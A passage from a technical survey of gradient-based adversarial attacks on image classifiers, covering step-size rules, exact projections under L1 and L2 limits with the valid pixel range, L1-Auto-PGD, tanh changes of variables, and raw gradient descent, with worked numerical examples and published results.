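Regret is the gap between the best possible loss and the loss at each step, added up over all T steps. Long and colleagues prove that the regret of AdaMSI-FGM grows no faster than √T, so the average gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T. If the attack saves its best point, the gap at that point is no larger than the average. Their bound removes a factor of √(log T) from earlier bounds for Adam-type methods with constant momentum.

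The proof assumes bounded gradients and a loss that is concave in the input, but it doesn't require the gradient to change smoothly. It also assumes that the step size shrinks over time, whereas the experiments used a constant one. Finally, it assumes that any two allowed points are at most ε apart. They can be 2ε apart, which affects the constants but not the rate.

With ten steps, those constants make the bound too large to guarantee anything. One of its terms doesn't depend on T and grows with the number of pixels and the square of the gradient's L1 norm. For λ = 0.6, this term alone exceeds the largest possible regret if the norm can be above about 1.8. If an attack raises the loss by just 1 within ε = 4/255, the norm must be at least about 64 somewhere in that range.

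Tao and colleagues prove a similar result for the average of AdaMI's iterates, again for a concave loss. They argue that the allowed region is so small that one can assume concavity "without loss of generality". That assumption can't hold for every network, because restarts made the attack on the logit-pairing networks far stronger. If the loss were concave in the allowed region, it would have no poor local maxima there, and restarts would add little to an attack with enough well-chosen steps.

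### One step size per training example

Adversarial training can also set the step size image by image. Training with a single sign step is cheap but prone to catastrophic overfitting, in which the network suddenly loses nearly all its robustness to PGD while its accuracy under FGSM often rises. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) reports that training images with large gradients are more likely to cause this. Its method, ATAS, gives those images smaller steps. For image i, it computes

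vᵢ = β · (previous vᵢ) + (1 − β)‖gᵢ‖₂² and αᵢ = γ/(c + √vᵢ).

The recommended settings for CIFAR-10 are β = 0.5, c = 0.01 and γ = 2cε. An image whose gradient norm stays near zero gets a step of almost 2ε. At a norm of 0.01 the step is ε, and at 0.1 it is 0.18ε.

In the journal version, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2023) report that ATAS consistently reduced catastrophic overfitting and improved robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, June 2026) includes a comparison that is much less favourable to ATAS. The table shows some of its results at ε = 8/255 for one network design. PathMNIST is a set of microscope images of tissue.

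| Attack used in training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 83.80% | 0.00% | 36.54% | 0.42% |
| De Jorge and colleagues' noisy step | 79.05% | 43.95% | 74.86% | 1.90% |
| ATAS | 87.25% | 37.25% | 62.50% | 0.94% |
| SORA | 79.90% | 43.83% | 84.88% | 35.54% |
| PGD, ten steps | 79.37% | 46.15% | 77.62% | 50.70% |

On CIFAR-10, ATAS avoided collapse and had the highest clean accuracy of any method that trains on attacked images, but its robust accuracy was well below that of the noisy step, as would be expected if its smaller steps made the training attack too weak. It collapsed on PathMNIST, where Teymourian and colleagues used the settings recommended for CIFAR-10. Because c is fixed, data with gradients of a different size may need another value. They could not run ATAS on Tiny ImageNet because the memory it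 needs grows with the size of the dataset.

SORA estimates one step size for all images from the curvature of the loss. It compares the slope of the loss in the attack's direction before and after the step, using gradients that training computes anyway. If the slope falls from 10 to 6 over one step, a quadratic loss would peak 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 steps from the start. SORA replaces the numerator with 0.02 and caps the result at 2ε. For the next batch, it draws a separate step size for each pixel value at random between 0 and that result. The separate draws hardly mattered on PathMNIST, where accuracy under ten-step PGD was 45.56% with them and 45.35% without. Without the curvature estimate, accuracy fell to 17.23%.

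## When the valid range meets an L1 or L2 limit

An L-infinity attack can enforce the perturbation limit and the valid range in either order. Under an L1 or L2 limit, however, the coordinates share one allowance. If a nearly white pixel can't be brightened enough to use its part, another pixel could use what is left, but an attack that enforces the two limits one after the other can leave it unused.

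Earlier L1 versions of PGD first project onto the norm ball, which contains every point within the perturbation limit, including invalid inputs, and then clip to the valid range. Suppose two pixels have the values 0.9 and 0.2, the L1 limit is 0.5, and a step would raise them by 0.6 and 0.5. Projecting onto the L1 ball subtracts the same amount from both changes until they add up to 0.5, which leaves 0.3 and 0.2. The first pixel can rise by only 0.1, so clipping leaves changes of 0.1 and 0.2, and 40% of the limit goes unused.

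| Method | Changes | Total change | Distance from the attempted point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, then clip | 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.58 |
| Clip, then ball | 0.05 and 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Exact projection | 0.1 and 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.51 |

Clipping first is better but still not exact, because the ball projection then moves the first pixel off its bound. But the total change is always the same as with the exact projection, because both methods keep the clipped changes if they fit within the limit and otherwise reduce the total to exactly the limit.

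The same thing happens under an L2 limit. Suppose the limit is 0.5, the attempted changes are 0.6 and 0.8, and the valid range allows the first value to change by only 0.1. Projecting onto the ball halves both changes, and clipping then leaves 0.1 and 0.4, a length of 0.41. The exact projection gives 0.1 and 0.49. *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) derives exact projections for both norms. Liang and colleagues claim only that clipping first and then projecting onto the L2 ball gives an allowed point.

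Croce and Hein (2021) argue in *Mind the Box* that the valid range matters most under L1 limits because these limits are much larger. For CIFAR-10, they use an L1 limit of 12, compared with the usual L2 limit of 0.5.

### One threshold for all coordinates

For each coordinate, let aᵢ be the size of the attempted change and rᵢ the room left in that direction, both measured from the original image. The exact L1 projection changes coordinate i by

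max{0, min{aᵢ − λ, rᵢ}},

where the threshold λ is the same for every coordinate. If clipping alone brings the total within ε, λ is zero. Otherwise it is the value at which the total equals ε. The ball projection uses the same formula without rᵢ, so it also counts movement that the valid range forbids. In the example with two pixels, this gives it a threshold of 0.3, when 0.1 would have been enough.

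As λ rises, the total change falls piecewise linearly. Each coordinate can change the slope at only two values of λ: aᵢ − rᵢ, where the coordinate comes off its bound, and aᵢ, where its change reaches zero. Croce and Hein's algorithm sorts all these values, goes through them until the total would fall below ε, and solves for λ on that linear piece. In the example, the total is 0.6 at λ = 0. The first pixel stays at its bound until λ reaches 0.5, so at first only the second pixel's change shrinks, and the total reaches 0.5 at λ = 0.1.

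Sorting takes O(d log d) time for d coordinates, the same order as the ordinary ball projection. Wang and colleagues had already found the same form of solution and located λ by repeatedly halving an interval. The extra computation takes little time compared with computing the gradients. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 100 iterations of Croce and Hein's full attack took 27 seconds, compared with about 25 for SLIDE, an L1 version of PGD that Tramèr and Boneh published in 2019.

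### What the approximation hides

Croce and Hein prove that projecting onto the ball and then clipping never gives a larger total change than the exact projection. The total change is strictly smaller when the attempted point is beyond the perturbation limit, its projection onto the ball is outside the valid range, and the exact projection reaches the limit. If the exact projection stays below the limit, the total change is still strictly smaller as long as the step changed at least one coordinate to a valid value.

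Part of the allowed set has been described as hidden from the attack. The approximation, which projects onto the ball and then clips to the valid range, can use the whole limit only if the clip changes nothing. It can therefore reach a point that uses the whole limit and has a pixel at its bound only when the projection puts that pixel exactly there. Small steps can still get close to such a point.

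In a simulation with random images and gradients, steps that changed fewer than about 50 coordinates ended far inside the L1 ball under the approximation, while the exact projection kept them on its surface. This problem affects SLIDE, which changes 31 coordinates per step on CIFAR-10.

### Why the steepest step changes several pixels

The steepest step under an L1 limit alone changes a single coordinate. With a limit of 12, it would move one pixel value by 12, even though the valid range is only 1 wide. When the valid range also applies, the best step for a linear loss moves the coordinate with the largest gradient to its bound, then the one with the next largest, and so on until the total change reaches the limit.

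| Size of gradient | Room | Change | Limit left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The result has two pixels at their bounds and uses the whole limit, so it is the kind of point that the approximation misses.

If pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a pixel can move by one half on average before it reaches the edge of the range, so an L1 limit of ε allows about 2ε such changes. For ε = 12, Croce and Hein calculate an average of 24.7. Real images can differ from this. On MNIST, a pixel that can move in the direction of its gradient usually has almost the whole range available, so the number of changes would be closer to ε.

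### L1-Auto-PGD

Changing about 25 of 3,072 coordinates at a time would make slow progress in an attack of 100 iterations. Croce and Hein's L1-Auto-PGD therefore starts by changing the fifth of all coordinates with the largest gradients, and later changes fewer. Each selected coordinate moves by the same amount, in the direction of its gradient's sign. The sizes of these moves add up to the step size, which starts at ε. The attack then applies the exact projection.

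After every 4% of the iterations, the attack resets both settings:

1. It counts the coordinates that differ from the original image in the best point so far. Each update will now change two thirds of that number.
2. If the new number is at least 95% of the previous one, it divides the step size by 1.5, down to a minimum of ε/10. Otherwise it resets the step size to ε and returns to the best point.

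Unlike the original Auto-PGD, this version can increase the step size again. While the number of changed coordinates is still falling, sparser updates can explore parts of the allowed set that denser ones did not, and large steps are useful there. Once that number stops falling, the attack probably needs finer steps.

The table shows an invented run of 100 iterations with ε = 12.

| Iteration | Coordinates changed in best point | Coordinates per update | Step size | Move per coordinate, in brightness levels |
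|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 614 | 12 | 5 |
| 4 | 600 | 400 | 12 | 8 |
| 8 | 390 | 260 | 12 | 12 |
| 12 | 380 | 253 | 8 | 8 |
| 16 | 375 | 250 | 5.3 | 5 |
| 20 | 300 | 200 | 12 | 15 |

The step size stays at 12 from iteration 0 to iteration 8, but each selected pixel moves more than twice as far at iteration 8 because fewer pixels share the step. Under an L1 limit, the distance each coordinate moves therefore depends on both the step size and the number of coordinates that share it.

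The full attack runs this procedure three times, with limits of 3ε, 2ε and ε, using 30%, 30% and 40% of the iterations. It projects the result of each run onto the next, smaller allowed set and continues from there. Croce and Hein expect the best points to be on the edges and corners of the allowed set, which are hard to find by moving along its surface. A larger L1 ball contains the same points in its interior, where the attack can approach them from more directions. In a 100-iteration attack, the first 60 iterations only find a good starting point for the last run, since their results may exceed the perturbation limit.

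### How much the exact projection adds

Croce and Hein ran four attacks on two CIFAR-10 networks, once with each projection. The exact projection gave a higher loss and lower robust accuracy in almost every case. It improved SLIDE and another older version of PGD only slightly, but improved L1-Auto-PGD more, especially on a network trained against L2 attacks.

Their larger comparison covers 12 networks but changes the projection, the sparsity and the schedule together. The table shows robust accuracy for five of these networks at ε = 12, after a single run of 100 iterations. The middle column gives SLIDE's best result across five settings for the number of coordinates changed per step.

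| Network | SLIDE, default | SLIDE, best of five | L1-Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against L1 attacks | 66.6% | 64.4% | 61.3% |
| Trained against all three norms | 53.2% | 51.7% | 49.7% |
| Trained against L2 attacks | 32.3% | 32.3% | 27.1% |
| Trained against L-infinity attacks | 19.7% | 19.7% | 13.1% |
| Defence that obscures gradients | 33.3% | 28.2% | 41.4% |

L1-Auto-PGD beat even the tuned SLIDE on 11 of the 12 networks. The exception is the network in the last row, where a gradient-free search lowered accuracy to 20.2%.

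Changing the wrong number of coordinates per step can weaken the attack far more than using the approximate projection does. On the network trained against L-infinity attacks, accuracy under SLIDE was 19.7% when each step changed 1% of the coordinates and 64.4% when it changed 10%.

L1-Auto-PGD's advantage over the best rival attacks also shrinks when those attacks get more computation. With ten restarts, an attack by Brendel and co-authors that follows the boundary between classes came within about half a percentage point of L1-Auto-PGD on several of the networks. But it is much slower on large images. For 100 steps on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, it took 3,612 seconds, while L1-Auto-PGD took 254.

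The difference was larger in adversarial training. When Croce and Hein trained a network on ten-step SLIDE attacks, it stayed robust to SLIDE but lost nearly all its robustness to L1-Auto-PGD. Changing 5% of the coordinates per SLIDE step instead of 1% prevented this loss but gave only about 50% robust accuracy. Training on ten steps of L1-Auto-PGD gave 59.7% robust accuracy against a collection of other attacks. Croce and Hein suspect that SLIDE's fixed sparsity limits training to too narrow a range of perturbations, but they did not establish the cause.

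### Scaling a perturbation to its full size

Sometimes a tester wants a perturbation of a given size, and clipping makes it smaller. Multiplying it by a larger factor helps, but it also causes more clipping. Rauber and Bethge (2020), in *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling*, solve this directly. For an image x and a perturbation δ, they find the factor η for which

‖clip(x + ηδ) − x‖ = ε,

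where clip enforces only the valid range.

Suppose three pixels have the values 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, δ is (12, 3, 4), and the L2 limit is 0.5. The length of δ is 13, so ordinary scaling multiplies δ by 0.5/13, or about 0.038.

| | First pixel | Second pixel | Third pixel | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | |
| Ordinary scaling | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary scaling, then clip | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
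| Clipping-aware scaling | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.50 |

To find the right factor, the algorithm first computes the factor η at which each pixel reaches its bound, which is 0.025 for the first pixel, 0.2 for the second and 0.225 for the third. Between 0.025 and 0.2, the first pixel contributes a constant 0.3² = 0.09 to the squared length, and the other two contribute (3² + 4²)η² = 25η². Setting 0.09 + 25η² equal to 0.25 gives η = 0.08, more than twice the ordinary factor.

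The same method works for any Lp norm with finite p ≥ 1, because the p-th power of the perturbation's length is piecewise linear in ηᵖ. It needs one sort instead of a repeated search, and it is differentiable. If ε is larger than the perturbation's length when every pixel is at its bound, no factor can make the perturbation long enough.

Rauber and Bethge use the method for random noise, where the tester wants every sample to have the full size. A gradient attack should not always use the full size, since the loss may peak inside the limit, but it can use the method to compute the exact L2 projection. In Wang and colleagues' solution, this projection multiplies all changes by one factor and then clips them. An attack can therefore clip the attempted point and keep the result if it is within the limit. Otherwise, it can scale the attempted changes by Rauber and Bethge's factor and then clip.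 Under an L1 limit, rescaling and projection differ because projection subtracts the same amount from the size of every change instead of scaling them all.

### A cap on each coordinate

Two papers from October 2026 add a cap c on how far any single coordinate may move. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, test how much of an L1 attack's success depends on a few large changes. The exact projection stays the same except that c replaces the room rᵢ wherever c is smaller. Shirian et al. find λ by halving an interval 32 times.

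They ran three attacks on six normally trained networks and looked for the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of each attack's success. In all 18 cases it was 32/255 or less. L1-Auto-PGD on an ImageNet network, for example, fooled 89.0% of images without a cap and 85.0% with a cap of 4/255. The median size of the largest change fell by about 80%. This is more informative than the median attack keeping 97% of its success, because the selection rule guarantees at least 95%.

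Networks trained to resist attacks gave mixed results. On two of them, trained against L-infinity attacks, every cap tested reduced L1-Auto-PGD's success by more than 5%.

SLIDE's uncapped runs used its original projection and its capped runs used the exact one, so its results mix the effect of the cap with the effect of the projection. Some attacks did better with a cap than without one. On a vision transformer, L1-Auto-PGD's success rate rose from 63.5% without a cap to 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so the uncapped search must have missed many adversarial examples. A tester using an L1 limit could therefore add some capped runs to an ordinary evaluation.

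Shirian and colleagues also compared projecting during the attack with clipping a finished perturbation to the cap, using a CIFAR-10 network and a cap of 16/255. Both attacks they tested succeeded about 92% of the time with projection during the attack. Clipping at the end reduced success to 46.7% for L1-Auto-PGD and to 3.8% for an attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation. Such a perturbation barely crosses the boundary between classes, so clipping even a little of it can undo the misclassification. The SparseFool paper had reported a similarly large drop from clipping finished images.

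This comparison shows the value of enforcing the limits inside the loop, but it doesn't test whether the projection there has to be exact. Shirian and Vadaei (2026) tested this in *Don't Waste the Noise*. Their limits allow an average change of 4/255 per coordinate, with caps of around 12/255 on individual coordinates. After each step, their attack clips to the caps, clips to the valid range and then projects onto the L1 ball. The table shows the share of images on which the attack succeeded with this sequence and with the exact projection.

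| Dataset | Images | In sequence | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 19.6% | 19.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 37.9% | 37.7% |
| ImageNet | 500 | 36.8% | 37.2% |

Each difference amounts to two images. One likely reason the differences are so small is the order, since clipping first always uses as much of the limit as the exact projection does. The steps were also small, at most about 2/255 per coordinate, so clipping had little to remove. Croce and Hein did find a benefit from exact projection, but they compared it with the opposite order and used longer, sparser steps.

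How the attack divided the limit among pixels mattered much more. Shirian and Vadaei added a loss term that favours changes where the original image has large gradients. On the same three sets of images, this raised the success rate by 9.4 to 14 percentage points. Even a randomly shuffled version of the term raised it by about four to five points, which suggests that taking sign steps in every coordinate spreads a shared limit too evenly. A version of L1-Auto-PGD adapted to the same limits was still stronger than their method.

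## Change of variables: attacks that cannot leave the range

Every attack described so far takes a step and then corrects any coordinates that have left the valid range. An attack can avoid this correction by searching over a new variable that can take any value and using a formula to convert each value into a valid pixel value. No step, however long, can then move a pixel out of range. But the step size now measures movement in the new variable, and how far the pixel moves also depends on its current value.

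### Three ways to handle the valid range

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner compare this idea with two forms of clipping. Their L2 attack has no fixed perturbation limit. It looks for the smallest perturbation δ that makes the network choose a given wrong class, by minimising

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ).

Here f is positive until the target class has the highest score and zero from then on, and c sets the balance between the two terms. To keep every pixel between 0 and 1, they tried three methods:

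1. Clip x + δ after every step, as PGD does.
2. Leave δ free, but put the clip inside the objective, so that the network receives clip(x + δ).
3. Write the pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimise w.

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1 without reaching either, so the third formula always gives a value between 0 and 1.

With the first method, an optimiser's momentum or similar record can include moves that clipping cancelled. The second method avoids this, but f is flat with respect to any pixel whose stored value is outside the range. Suppose a pixel's best value is 0.95 and a large step takes its stored value to 1.3. The network receives 1, and would still receive 1 if the stored value fell to 1.2, so the derivative of f for this pixel is zero. Gradient descent therefore doesn't move the pixel back towards 0.95.

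In Carlini and Wagner's objective, the distance term can still move the stored value back toward the valid range if it uses the unclipped δ. An attack that only raises the loss within a fixed limit has no such term. Yang and colleagues' method also stores an unclipped perturbation, but δ can keep changing because the method adds the gradient at the clipped input directly to it, without multiplying by the clip's zero slope.

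Carlini and Wagner ran all three methods on MNIST. The table shows the average L2 length of the perturbations (shorter is better) for one of their best choices of f. Every attack succeeded with this f.

| Method | Easiest target class | Random target class | Hardest target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip after every step | 1.95 | 3.41 | 5.89 |
| Clip inside the objective | 2.18 | 4.11 | 7.50 |
| tanh | 1.94 | 3.47 | 6.03 |

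Because of the flat spot, perturbations were 12% to 27% longer than with clipping after every step. Perturbation lengths under the tanh method and clipping after every step differed by less than 3%. These runs used 10,000 iterations of Adam for each value of c, so the results may not hold for an attack with ten or twenty steps. With a poorer f, based on class probabilities instead of scores, the tanh method reached a random target class in 44% of cases, compared with 74% for clipping after every step.

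### The Centered Initial Attack

Carlini and Wagner's formula enforces only the valid range. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Enhanced Attacks on Defensively Distilled Deep Neural Networks*, extended it to the feasible interval, so it also enforces a perturbation limit. Addad, Kodjabachian and Meyer (2018), in *Clipping Free Attacks Against Artificial Neural Networks*, published the same idea four months later, calling it the Centered Initial Attack.

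If the valid range runs from a to b, the feasible interval of a pixel x runs from

low = max(a, x − ε) to high = min(b, x + ε).

Its centre is m = (low + high)/2 and its half-width is h = (high − low)/2. The attack writes the altered pixel as

z = m + h · tanh(r)

and optimises r. Since tanh(r) is always between −1 and 1, z is always between low and high.

With ε = 8/255, the feasible interval for the grey pixel at 0.5 has centre 0.5 and half-width 0.0314. The interval for the nearly black pixel at 0.01 runs from 0 to 0.0414, so its centre and half-width are both 0.0207.

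| r | tanh(r) | Grey pixel | Nearly black pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.762 | 0.4761 | 0.0049 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5000 | 0.0207 |
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.5239 | 0.0364 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.5312 | 0.0413 |

The attack starts with r = 0 everywhere, which puts every pixel at the centre of its interval and gives the method its name. The grey pixel therefore starts at its original value, but the nearly black pixel starts 0.0107 above its original value.

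Addad and colleagues give separate formulas for pixels near each end of the range, and the one for the lower end contains an error. The interval there runs from a to x + ε, so the half-width should be (x + ε − a)/2, but they print (x + ε + a)/2, which is the centre. The two are equal only when a = 0. Their images use the range from 0 to 1, so the error doesn't affect their results. For inputs scaled from −1 to 1, a pixel at −0.98 with ε = 0.06 should have a half-width of 0.04. The printed formula gives −0.96, which would let the pixel take any value between −1.92 and 0 instead of keeping it between −1 and −0.92.

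The formula also works with a different ε for each pixel. Addad and colleagues altered only a 50-pixel band along the top and right of a picture of a spider, and the network classified the picture as a dog. Ordinary clipping can use a separate ε for each pixel just as easily, although they count this as an advantage over existing attacks.

### Evidence for avoiding the clip

The main illustration in the 2018 paper is a picture of a guitar, which the attack should make the classifier label "potpie" within a limit of 4 brightness levels. After 20 iterations, Carlini and Wagner's attack reached 95% confidence in the target class, but clipping the finished image to the limit reduced this to 88%. The Centered Initial Attack reached 96%.

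One image proves very little, and the clipped attack succeeded on it too, since 88% confidence still makes "potpie" the predicted class. The comparison also uses the weakest form of clipping, a single clip at the end. Carlini and Wagner's attack minimises L2 length and ignores any limit on each pixel until that clip. Shirian and colleagues point out that the optimiser can't make up for it. If the attack clips after every step instead, the optimiser can respond, but Addad and colleagues did not test that.

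In the paper's larger experiments, on 1,000 ImageNet images, the attack produced the chosen wrong class 97.6% of the time on one adversarially trained network with a limit of 4 levels. Against a vote of five networks, it succeeded on 83.0% of images at 4 levels and 99.8% at 16. These experiments also include no attack that clips but uses the same loss, optimiser and number of iterations, so the results can't show how much of the success comes from avoiding the clip.

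Liu and colleagues compare their method with Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, but both use tanh, so the comparison does not isolate its effect. On ImageNet, their method took 4.27 seconds per image, while the L2 attack took 79.80, and the largest change to any pixel averaged 1.5 levels instead of 12.1. Their method was probably faster because it dropped the distance term and with it the search for a good value of c, and its changes were smaller because it allowed each pixel to change by at most 2 levels.

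### Slow movement near the bounds

The price of the new variable follows from the chain rule. Write u for tanh(r), so that u = 0 is the centre of the interval and u = ±1 are its ends. The slope of tanh is 1 − u². If the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel is g, its gradient with respect to r is

g · h · (1 − u²).

A plain gradient step with step size α changes r by α times this amount. The pixel then moves by about h(1 − u²) times the change in r, which comes to

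α · g · h² · (1 − u²)².

The slope appears twice, once in the gradient and once when the change in r becomes a change in the pixel.

| u | Distance from the bound, in half-widths | Plain gradient step, relative to the centre | Step of fixed length in r, relative to the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.036 | 0.19 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0004 | 0.02 |

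The h² also matters. At the centre of its interval, the nearly black pixel moves only 43% as far as the grey one for the same g, because its interval is narrower.

These attacks never quite reach a bound, but this does little harm. At a limit of 8 levels, a grey pixel with u = 0.99 has changed by 7.92 levels, which rounds to 8 when the attack saves the image. The harm is greater when a pixel is close to the wrong bound, because it moves back slowly. If its gradient reverses at u = 0.99, a plain gradient step moves it about 2,500 times less than the same gradient would at the centre, whereas an ordinary sign step moves it by α.

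Small steps near a bound can also help. In the earlier example with a peak at +7 and a limit of 8, a step of 0.2 in r moves the pixel by about 1.6 levels at the centre but only about 0.4 levels near the peak, so the attack overshoots less. This benefit depends on the peak being near a bound, because if the peak were at 0, the steps would be longest where they need to be short.

### What Adam offsets

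Adam's rescaling offsets part of this slowdown. If a pixel's gradient in r stays steady, Adam changes r by roughly the step size, whether the gradient is large or small. This removes one of the two slope factors, so the pixel moves as in the last column of the table. At u = 0.99 it still moves 50 times more slowly than at the centre.

Addad and colleagues found Adam the fastest optimiser and used 20 steps of 0.2. With a steady gradient, these steps can take r from 0 to about 4, where tanh(r) is 0.9993, so an attack starting at the centre can get very close to either bound. Crossing the interval takes more steps, because going from u = 0.99 to u = −0.99 changes r by 5.3, which requires 27 steps of 0.2. The reach rule still applies, but with distance measured in r.

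As a pixel approaches a bound, its gradient in r shrinks. Adam's scaling normally removes this effect from the step size, but the steps can still shrink if the running average contains the earlier, larger gradients. Addad and colleagues averaged over far fewer past steps, with weights of 0.1 for past gradients and 0.6 for past squared gradients instead of the usual 0.9 and 0.999.

Liu and Lyu's results in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Local Mixup* (2024) suggest that this matters. They use the same tanh formula with ten steps of Adam, but omit its usual correction for running averages that start at zero. A step size of 1.0 in r worked well, while smaller ones weakened the attack and larger ones brought no clear benefit. They also varied the weight given to past squared gradients while using only the latest gradient for the direction. The table shows how often a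 second network assigned the chosen wrong class to images made on ResNet-50.

| Weight of past squares | Success on DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35.5% |
| 0.5 | 61.9% |
| 0.1 | 63.2% |
| 0 (a sign step in r) | 62.4% |

The long memory can make a pixel slow to reverse. For example, a pixel that starts at r = 0 takes a first step of 3.2 instead of 1, because its first squared gradient enters the average with a weight of only 0.1. This step takes it to u = 0.996, where the slope is 0.7% of its value at the centre. If the loss gradient then reverses at full strength, the next step moves r back by only about 0.02. With a sign step, r would go to 1 and then return to 0.

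Liu and Lyu measured success on a second network, which is only indirect evidence of how well the attack maximises the loss on the first. They did not compare tanh and clipping with the rest of the method unchanged. Their full method beat five older attacks, but it also mixed transformed copies of the image and used a different loss and step rule.

### Starting at a bound

To start from the original image, the attack has to find the r that produces it, using the inverse of tanh:

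r = ½ · ln((1 + u)/(1 − u)).

The formula divides by zero for a pixel at its upper bound, where u is 1, and takes the logarithm of zero for a pixel at its lower bound. Replacing the infinite value with a large finite one doesn't solve the problem. The slope at r = −10 is less than 0.00000001, so the pixel will hardly ever move, and on MNIST this would affect most of the image.

Carlini and Wagner avoid division by zero by scaling tanh by slightly more than one half, so that a white pixel corresponds to a tanh value just below 1. Starting at the centre of every interval avoids the problem entirely.

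*ZOO* (2017), a black-box attack, estimates each gradient by evaluating the model at two nearby points. On MNIST, these estimates could vanish in the slow region of tanh, where pixels are close to 0 or 1, because of limited numerical precision, so *ZOO* clipped after each update instead. On CIFAR-10, where most pixels are not close to a bound, it converged faster with tanh than with clipping.

### Sigmoid, arctangent and sine

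Other bounded functions can replace tanh. The sigmoid, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, equals tanh(r/2). It therefore gives the same attack if the step size is four times as large for a plain gradient step, or twice as large for a step of fixed length.

*Daedalus* (2019), an attack on object detectors, chooses tanh over the sigmoid and the arctangent because tanh generally gives larger gradients. The advantage over the sigmoid is only a difference in step size. The arctangent has a more serious drawback because it flattens much sooner. At u = 0.9 its slope is 0.016, compared with 0.19 for tanh.

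If the change of variables uses a sine, z = m + h · sin(r), the slope of the sine is cos(r), whose square is 1 − u². A plain gradient step then moves the pixel in proportion to 1 − u², instead of (1 − u²)² as with tanh.

| u | tanh, plain gradient step | Sine, plain gradient step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.036 | 0.19 |
| 0.99 | 0.0004 | 0.02 |

The sine also reaches each bound at a finite value, r = ±π/2. If a step carries r past π/2, the pixel moves back from the bound into its interval, and the gradient in r changes sign and pushes r back towards π/2. Because the sine repeats, a very long step can put the pixel anywhere in its interval. For example, a step of π from the centre returns the pixel to the centre.

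Physicists have long used this map to fit models whose parameters have limits. MINUIT, a minimisation program from the particle physics laboratory CERN, applies it to every parameter with two bounds. According to *Getting the Right Minimum with Limits* in its manual, the search can become "blocked" at a limit. The slope of the sine is exactly zero there, so a black pixel that starts at r = −π/2 doesn't move. *SinParameterTransformation* in ROOT, CERN's data analysis software, keeps starting values slightly inside the bounds.

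Another page of the manual, *The transformation for parameters with limits*, advises against setting limits that a problem doesn't need, because the map makes a linear problem non-linear. Likewise, when the loss is linear, an attack that uses tanh needs many steps to get close to the point that one large, clipped sign step reaches exactly.

The case against clipping is stronger in curve fitting than in attacks. *Bounds Implementation*, from the documentation of the fitting library lmfit, explains that resetting a value at its bound keeps the algorithm from determining the derivatives. This is the same flat-spot problem described earlier, and PGD avoids it by computing each gradient at the clipped input.

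Addad and colleagues tried tanh, the sigmoid and the sine, and reported "similar results". This is plausible with Adam and 20 steps starting from the centre, because even the sigmoid, the slowest of the three, can reach 96% of the half-width.

### Limits that coordinates share

The map bounds each coordinate separately, so it can't enforce an L1 or L2 limit. An attack can instead penalise the perturbation's size, as Carlini and Wagner do for L2. *EAD* (2017) adds β times the perturbation's L1 norm to their objective. This should favour changing fewer pixels, but the L1 penalty worked badly with tanh in that paper.

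Two methods minimised this objective on MNIST. One used the tanh change of variables and Adam. The other took a gradient step on the rest of the objective, restored every pixel that had changed by at most β, shrank larger changes by β, and clipped the result to the valid range. Both reached the target class every time.

| β | Average L1 length, tanh | Average L1 length, shrinking and clipping |
|---|---|---|
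| 0 | 22.46 | 22.63 |
| 0.001 | 22.42 | 17.40 |
| 0.01 | 22.27 | 13.56 |

With tanh, the L1 penalty had almost no effect. *EAD* suggests that gradient steps may handle the penalty poorly because its slope jumps where a pixel's change is zero. This problem would also affect an attack that clips, so tanh may not be the direct cause. But the shrinking step works on the pixel values themselves, so an attack that optimises w instead can't use it.

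## Attacks that leave the range and come back

A change of variables makes it impossible for a step to leave the range. Other attacks let intermediate points exceed the limits, as long as the final input satisfies them. L1-Auto-PGD does this in its early phases, which use larger limits than the final phase. Raw gradient descent (RGD), by Yang and colleagues, and Constrained Gradient Descent both do it under an L-infinity limit.

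### What raw gradient descent remembers

RGD adds each raw gradient to a stored perturbation δ and uses a clipped copy of δ only to compute gradients and produce the final image. The table shows two pixels, A and B, which can each change by at most 8 brightness levels. PGD here also uses raw gradients, so the attacks differ only in what they store. For simplicity, the table uses the same attempted steps for both attacks.

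| Step | A: attempted move | A: PGD | A: RGD, stored | A: RGD, clipped | B: attempted move | B: PGD | B: RGD, stored | B: RGD, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +20 | 8 | 20 | 8 | +6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | +12 | 8 | 32 | 8 | +4 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| 3 | −6 | 2 | 26 | 8 | −6 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | −6 | −4 | 20 | 8 | −6 | −4 | −2 | −2 |
| 5 | −6 | −8 | 14 | 8 | −6 | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| 6 | −6 | −8 | 8 | 8 | −6 | −8 | −14 | −8 |
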